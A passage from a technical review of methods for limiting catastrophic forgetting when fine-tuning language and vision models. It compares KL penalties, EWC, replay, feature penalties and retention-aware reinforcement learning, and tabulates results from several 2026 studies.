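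One version stores no old data. It penalizes drift in features that a new task hardly uses, measured on that task's text, while the model learns the task. The other version stores 200 training sequences from each earlier task and limits how much features change on them. The table gives average scores, out of 100, after a sequence of eight varied tasks (TRACE) or ten biomedical ones. O-LoRA, an alternative without a penalty, gives each task its own low-rank adapter, orthogonal to the earlier ones.

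| Method | Gemma-2 9B, varied | Gemma-2 9B, biomedical | Llama-3.1 8B, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.9 | 48.2 | 55.6 |
| EWC | 52.4 | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 53.9 | 50.1 | 57.5 |
| Feature penalty, stored sequences | 55.9 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| O-LoRA | 62.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

On the varied tasks, EWC substantially protected Gemma's earlier skills. The model retained 90% of its score on each task on average, compared with 69% without protection, and its average score immediately after learning each task was 58.4, compared with 56.4. A penalty 100 times stronger raised retention to 99% but cut the average score after learning to 41.2, so it clearly resisted the new training. On the biomedical tasks, EWC barely changed retention. All the methods used the same learning rate within each benchmark, so these results don't show whether unprotected training at a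 lower learning rate would have done as well.

The feature penalty without old data was only slightly better than EWC, and for Gemma on the varied tasks the difference was within one standard deviation across three seeds. Stored sequences helped much more on the biomedical tasks, which again suggests that the data used matters at least as much as where the penalty is applied.

Ning and colleagues also measured how selectively each method protects a task. Protecting the neurons most important to one task constrained another task's features 91% to 96% as much as the first task's own. Protecting sparse-autoencoder features instead reduced this to 43% to 61%. These figures measure geometric overlap rather than forgetting, but they are consistent with EWC's trade-off at high penalty strengths.

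It is less certain that the budget itself helps. In single-seed tests, the final score stayed between 53.8 and 55.0 for budgets at the 90th to 95th percentiles. At the 80th percentile, training became unstable and the score fell to 42.0. Tightening the budget can therefore hurt, but the smallest budget in the published tests was still well above zero, the value EWC uses. The requirement to move had a clearer effect, raising the score from 48.0 to 53.8 when added to the drift penalty.

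### Four penalties and a gentler recipe

When different penalties give the same result, the cause may be the training settings they share. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find useful written procedures, or skills, in a library of 34,396. The model represents tasks and skills as vectors and retrieves the skills closest to each task, but doesn't generate text. They trained it mostly on synthetic tasks and tested it on both synthetic and real ones.

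One paper compared L2, EWC, distillation of the old model's similarity scores, and an "anchor" penalty on changes to the vectors. With the full training mixture, all four had the same recall on real tasks, and their recall on synthetic tasks differed by less than 0.2 points. The paper credits these methods with preventing the forgetting seen in an aggressive run without a penalty. But compared with that run, all four also used a lower LoRA rank and a quarter of the learning rate, and they trained only the attention layers.

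The paper's appendix contains the missing control, which uses the gentler recipe with the anchor penalty set to zero. The table shows the average percentage of relevant skills among the top ten results, with the trained models averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Synthetic tasks | Real tasks, first set (21) | Real tasks, second set (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.9 | 85.0 |
| Aggressive, rank 16, no penalty | 58.6 | 50.5 | 58.3 |
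| Gentle, rank 8, no penalty | 60.9 | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Gentle, rank 8, anchor penalty | 61.0 | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Gentle, rank 32, no penalty | 61.4 | 51.5 | 81.7 |
| Gentle, rank 32, anchor penalty | 61.5 | 50.1 | 78.3 |

At rank 8, the model retained just as much without the penalty, so the gentler settings explain the improvement over the aggressive run. This control covers only the anchor penalty, but the other three methods produced nearly identical results under the same settings. Murtaza and colleagues note that rank mattered far more than the anchor's strength. At rank 32, the model forgot some of what it knew despite the anchor penalty, although with so few real tasks, the small differences between the two rank-32 runs could be noise.

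## Can the penalty be aimed at what should be kept?

A developer who adds an output penalty chooses which prompts and responses it applies to, the direction of the KL divergence and the reference model. The usual RLHF penalty uses the new task's prompts, all the responses the model samples, reverse KL and a copy of the model from the start of training. Several experiments from 2026 change these choices, and some of these changes protect old skills while barely reducing new learning.

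### Computing the penalty on the old task's prompts

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* computes the penalty on retention prompts, which developers choose to exercise a skill worth keeping. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on chat. In the chat stage, a reward model scored the responses, and the penalty applied only to a pool of 512 math problems. The reference was the model from the end of the math stage.

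Math accuracy and chat reward have different scales, so the paper normalizes both. For math, 100 is the accuracy before chat training and 0 is the accuracy after chat training without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training without a penalty. A math score of 75 means the penalty prevented three quarters of the forgetting, averaged over three tests.

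| Penalty on math prompts | 0.6B: math | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: math | 1.7B: chat | 4B: math | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Reverse KL, right answers only | 48 | 87 | 5 | 102 | 4 | 89 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Forward KL, right answers only | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

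Without a penalty, chat training cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average math accuracy from 58.6% to 35.0%. With a forward KL penalty, accuracy fell only to 52.1% and the chat score was almost the same, which is evidence that the penalty protected the model's existing math ability.

All the penalized runs applied the penalty on math prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a penalty on the chat prompts would have worked. The three tests also covered only math, the skill that the retention prompts exercised. The penalty also slows training. For the smallest model, forward KL lengthened the first training step from 205 seconds to 310, mainly because math responses are long.

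### Forward or reverse KL

Forward KL protected the two larger models' math skills much better than reverse KL. Developers can generate and store the reference model's responses before training, and minimizing forward KL on them is the same as supervised fine-tuning. Each update raises the probability of answers the model used to give, even if it no longer gives them. Reverse KL uses samples from the model being trained, and a method the model has stopped using hardly ever appears in them.

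The comparison also depends on the penalty strength, β. The researchers tuned β only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and chose 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL. Other values tended either to hold back chat learning or to increase forgetting.

The largest model's score of −340 exaggerates a real failure. The normalization divides by the amount the unpenalized model forgot, which was only 5.5 points on one test, MATH-500. The model with reverse KL fell from 91.4% to 48.5% on that test, which gives a normalized score of −685. But its average math accuracy also ended at 23.6%, compared with 56.0% without a penalty, and its chat score was lower too. Resistance to change can't explain this result, because the model forgot more as well as learning less. Training probably became unstable, perhaps because the researchers had chosen β for a smaller model.

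Reverse KL can work well when training computes it exactly and on suitable inputs, as Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) found with robots in *Dream to Remember*. They froze a large pretrained control policy and trained a small module to steer it by choosing the random noise from which the policy generates actions. While the module learned a new task, they penalized its reverse KL from its earlier behavior on the tasks to be kept. Because the module outputs a normal distribution over noise, the divergence has an exact formula and doesn't need to be estimated from samples.

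The researchers kept only a few initial observations of each old task instead of full recordings. A learned simulator, called a world model, then generated what the robot would encounter next under its earlier behavior. Average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8% over a sequence of eight simulated tasks with the penalty, but ended about where it began without it. Fine-tuning the policy itself with LoRA reduced average success to 11.7%.

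In another set of tasks, the world model was too inaccurate to train new skills but accurate enough for the penalty. Success on the old tasks ended 1.6 points above its original level with the penalty and 30.8 points below that level without it. Retention inputs may therefore not need to be very realistic, at least for a small steering module.

### Which responses to preserve

Forward KL on all the stored answers also trains the model to repeat the reference model's mistakes. Yet leaving out the wrong answers made little difference in the math and chat experiment: the 1.7-billion-parameter model's normalized math score was 72.9 with all answers and 73.3 with only the right ones. The earlier formulas, in which a full KL penalty holds accuracy below 100%, apply when a reward is raising accuracy on the same prompts. Here the reward applied only to chat, so there was little improvement in math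 for the penalty to block.

CoKL is designed to preserve only the relative probabilities of right answers. Fine-tuning on stored right answers also raises the model's total chance of being right, so CoKL adds a correction that lowers the probability of right answers the model currently gives. This cancels the increase on average, so that only the proportions among right answers matter.

If none of the model's eight current responses to a problem is right, there is nothing to lower, and the update becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the stored right answers. The chance of this is 0.4% when the model is right half the time, but 66% when it is right one time in twenty. In effect, CoKL replays right answers but pushes accuracy up much less on problems the model still solves.

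An ablation on the 1.7-billion-parameter model shows that nearly all of CoKL's benefit comes from the stored answers. Without them, the normalized math score dropped from 75 to 4. Removing the canceling term instead, which turns CoKL into forward KL on right answers only, lowered the math score from 75 to 73 and the chat score from 101 to 98.

CoKL's margin over that simpler method is small. Its unnormalized math accuracy was 0.4 points lower for the smallest model, 0.4 higher for the middle one and 0.04 higher for the largest. Its clearest advantage was in the smallest model's chat reward, 74.4 compared with 69.3. The CoKL paper doesn't report how much these results vary between training runs, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

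Another ablation supports the idea behind the canceling term. The researchers added a loss meant to raise math accuracy whenever it fell below the reference model's. Retention did not consistently improve, and the chat score fell for all three models, from 101 to 92 for the smallest.

### Choosing among right answers to the new task

Developers who have no old prompts can still influence which solutions the model learns on new prompts. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They split 200 classes of images into ten tasks and used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B on one task after another, with five labeled images per class. Some responses that earned full reward were much further than others from the model as it was at the end of the previous task.

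A pilot experiment used groups in which every response was correct. Forgetting decreased when the reward was removed from responses with above-average divergence, and increased when only high-divergence responses were rewarded. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two versions differed only in which correct answers they reinforced.

Their full method, retention-aware policy optimization (RaPO), adds a bonus to each response's reward:

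bonus = 0.5 · exp(−20d).

Here d is the response's average log-probability per token under the current model minus its average under the previous task's model, or zero if the difference is negative. A response with d = 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.41, and one with d = 0.1 gets 0.07. The bonus can't exceed 0.5, while a right answer gets 1 for accuracy, so a familiar wrong answer can't outscore an equally well-formatted right one.

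The bonus matters most when several responses are correct. Plain GRPO gives them equal advantages, but RaPO favors those closer to the previous model. RaPO also scales advantages by a running average of the spread in rewards. This average carries over between tasks, so switching tasks doesn't abruptly change the size of the updates.

| Task sequence | GRPO: final score | GRPO: forgetting | RaPO: final score | RaPO: forgetting |
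|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 10 sets of image classes | 74.7 | 20.0 | 85.9 | 4.7 |
| CUB-200, 10 sets of bird species | 28.7 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 19.1 |
| Kinetics-200, 5 sets of video classes | 70.3 | 30.4 | 74.2 | 16.8 |
| COCO, 5 sets of objects to locate | 14.6 | 6.7 | 19.3 | 1.4 |
| DomainNet, 6 visual styles | 64.5 | 0.3 | 66.3 | 0.2 |

RaPO seems to have reduced new learning somewhat compared with GRPO. Adding the forgetting on earlier tasks back to the final score gives a rough estimate of the best score on each task. On ImageNet-R, this is about 93% for GRPO and 90% for RaPO. On the birds, it is about 70% and 62%. There was no apparent reduction on COCO. The classification figures overstate both learning and forgetting, because the prompt lists every class seen so far and the question gets harder as the list grows. On ImageNet-R, the model chooses among 20 classes after the first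 task and 200 after the last.

The bonus accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement. On ImageNet-R, the running average alone reduced forgetting from 20.0 to 13.2 points, and the bonus alone reduced it to 8.4. The ordinary KL penalty reduced GRPO's forgetting only from 22.9 to 20.0, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Lou and colleagues did not vary the strength of that penalty, so a stronger one might have reduced forgetting further.

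### Which model should be the reference?

The same researchers tried four reference models for the RaPO bonus on ImageNet-R.

| Reference model | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Model after the previous task | 85.9 | 4.7 |
| Running average of earlier models | 84.9 | 5.7 |
| Model after the first task | 83.9 | 7.2 |
| Original pretrained model | 82.7 | 9.4 |

Each step is about as large as the variation between runs, but the order was the same for object detection. A more recent reference has learned more of the tasks in the sequence, so it is a better guide to preserving them. But the tests covered only those tasks. A test of skills from pretraining might favor the original model, since the previous task's model may already have lost some of them.

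Tharwat and colleagues use the steering module's most recent version as the reference for tasks it has already learned, and the original, unsteered behavior as the reference for the robot's other skills. A language-model developer could do something similar with stored responses, for example by taking coding answers from the original model and math answers from a later version that is better at math.

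In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student model, shown extra information such as a worked solution, so we might expect the method to preserve old skills too. *Denser ≠ Better* tested this by comparing self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) with GRPO.

With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned individual subjects quickly. After math training, it scored 56.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But after further training on science, tool use and coding, its math score fell to 34.4%. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, below the 48.9% it had before any training. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category.

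Results were worse when the teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at every step, with scores collapsing to near zero in the third stage. In math training alone, the average score over five tests was 65.3% with this teacher, 71.9% with a frozen one and 72.9% with one that was replaced every ten steps and frozen in between. The paper's explanation is that self-distillation copies the teacher's errors and formatting habits along with its useful behavior. If the teacher then changes to match the student, each round can reinforce those errors.

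*Denser ≠ Better* compares self-distillation with reinforcement learning, so its results don't contradict the earlier finding by Joshi and colleagues that self-distillation can offer a better trade-off than SFT.

### When the old prompts are unavailable

Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting requires low divergence on old prompts, but they also propose a method that doesn't store any, continual policy optimization (CPO). It penalizes changes in weights instead. After each task, CPO adds the weights in each matrix that changed most during training to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalizes the absolute change in each protected weight since the end of the previous task.

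The method assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task matter most to that task. For plain gradient descent, Luo and colleagues prove that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher importance times another factor. Ranking by movement therefore agrees with ranking by importance only if that factor doesn't vary too much between weights. An optimizer such as Adam would weaken the connection.

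They tested CPO on the sequence of five image-and-text tasks described earlier, with three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table compares CPO with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

| Model | Method | Just after each task | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 2B | CPO | 65.3 | 53.8 | 11.5 |
| 4B | GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 4B | CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |
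| 8B | GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 | 13.8 |
| 8B | CPO | 69.2 | 67.5 | 1.8 |

CPO nearly eliminated the fall for the two larger models, and new learning dropped by at most 0.4 points, so this looks like protection. More than half of the improvement in their final averages comes from navigation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the final navigation score was 73.7% with CPO and 43.2% with GSPO.

The choice of weights and the form of the penalty both mattered. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights in the 4-billion-parameter model gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as without protection. Protecting the right weights but penalizing squared changes instead of absolute ones gave 57.4%. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, and Luo and colleagues suggest that many such changes can add up to forgetting.

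### Replaying general data

A developer who has examples of an old skill can train on them again. This replay resembles a forward-KL penalty, but its answers can come from people, other models or a checker, so they can be better than the reference model's.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared replay with and without a penalty in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems with images while replaying examples of locating objects and reading text. Their method, RECAP, also gives more weight to training objectives whose losses are still falling or fluctuating. The table shows four of their nine tests.

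| Training | Locating objects (LISA) | Reading text (OCRBench v2) | Academic questions (MMMU-Pro) | Visual mathematics (MathVerse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Plain replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Plain replay with KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Plain replay prevented the loss in locating objects, but the model learned less mathematics, presumably because reasoning problems made up a smaller share of its training. Adding a KL penalty to replay lowered the scores on eight of the nine tests. On the ninth, reading text, the penalty prevented a small decline that occurred with replay alone, even though the replayed data included text-reading examples. The penalty therefore mostly resisted learning here and showed only one sign of protecting an existing capability.

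RECAP had the best result in all four columns, but it isn't clear how much the adjusted weights contributed. At its default setting, an objective whose priority score is 0.3 higher than another's gets only about 6% more weight. Phan and colleagues report that reward fluctuations differed by roughly 0.3 later in training. An adjustment this small seems unlikely to explain a gain of nearly five points in visual mathematics, although larger adjustments early in training may have helped. The published scores don't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

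### Skills that nobody listed

Retention prompts and replay both require someone to decide which skills matter and to find examples of them. Protecting one skill can also make another worse. In the earlier example with two weights, a strong penalty on the old task changes the weights by (−1, 1) instead of (0.2, 0.4). Suppose the output for a skill nobody chose to protect is the first weight minus the second. That output then changes by −2 instead of −0.2, so protecting the old task makes the damage to the other skill ten times as large.

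Adding the second skill to the list would protect it, but then no change in the two weights could teach the new task without affecting one of the old skills. Such conflicts are much easier to avoid in a language model, which has billions of weights, but every additional skill still limits the available changes and adds to the computation needed for training.

Luo and colleagues tested skills outside their training sequence, and the results are mostly encouraging, but two declines don't show up in the averages. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average over 11 benchmark scores was 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, the same model scored 68.2% before training, 59.9% after GSPO and 49.4% after CPO. The drop with CPO was more than twice the drop with GSPO, even though CPO raised the average. The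 2-billion-parameter model's average hardly changed with CPO, but its score on a counting test fell from 83.3% to 65.4%.

*Denser ≠ Better* found that, after self-distillation, scores fell most on tests that were moderately similar to the training material and mostly improved on tests that were very similar or very different. It measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the text. Scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), for example, fell after training on math, science, tool use or coding. If other training methods follow the same pattern, retention prompts should include skills related to the new task as well as unrelated ones. But the evidence comes from a limited set of tests and can't reveal every skill at risk.

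### Faults worth losing

A full KL penalty on retention prompts also preserves the reference model's faults. The reference model in the 1.7-billion-parameter math experiment got about 41% of its test answers wrong, so a developer would not want to preserve all its behavior.

For mathematics, a program can remove the reference model's wrong answers before training, but problems the model never solves are still left out because there is no right answer to store. For advice or conversation, a developer may not know that the reference model flatters users or states guesses too confidently, and its responses to retention prompts would then teach the trained model to keep doing so. Examples with independently checked answers can correct these faults. The ordinary helpful answers that Kaczér and colleagues mixed into harmful training data can too, if they don't have the same faults.

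A weak reference model can also be a poor guide to a new subject. Lou and colleagues therefore applied the RaPO bonus only from the second task onward, after the model had learned enough about the images to have something worth preserving.
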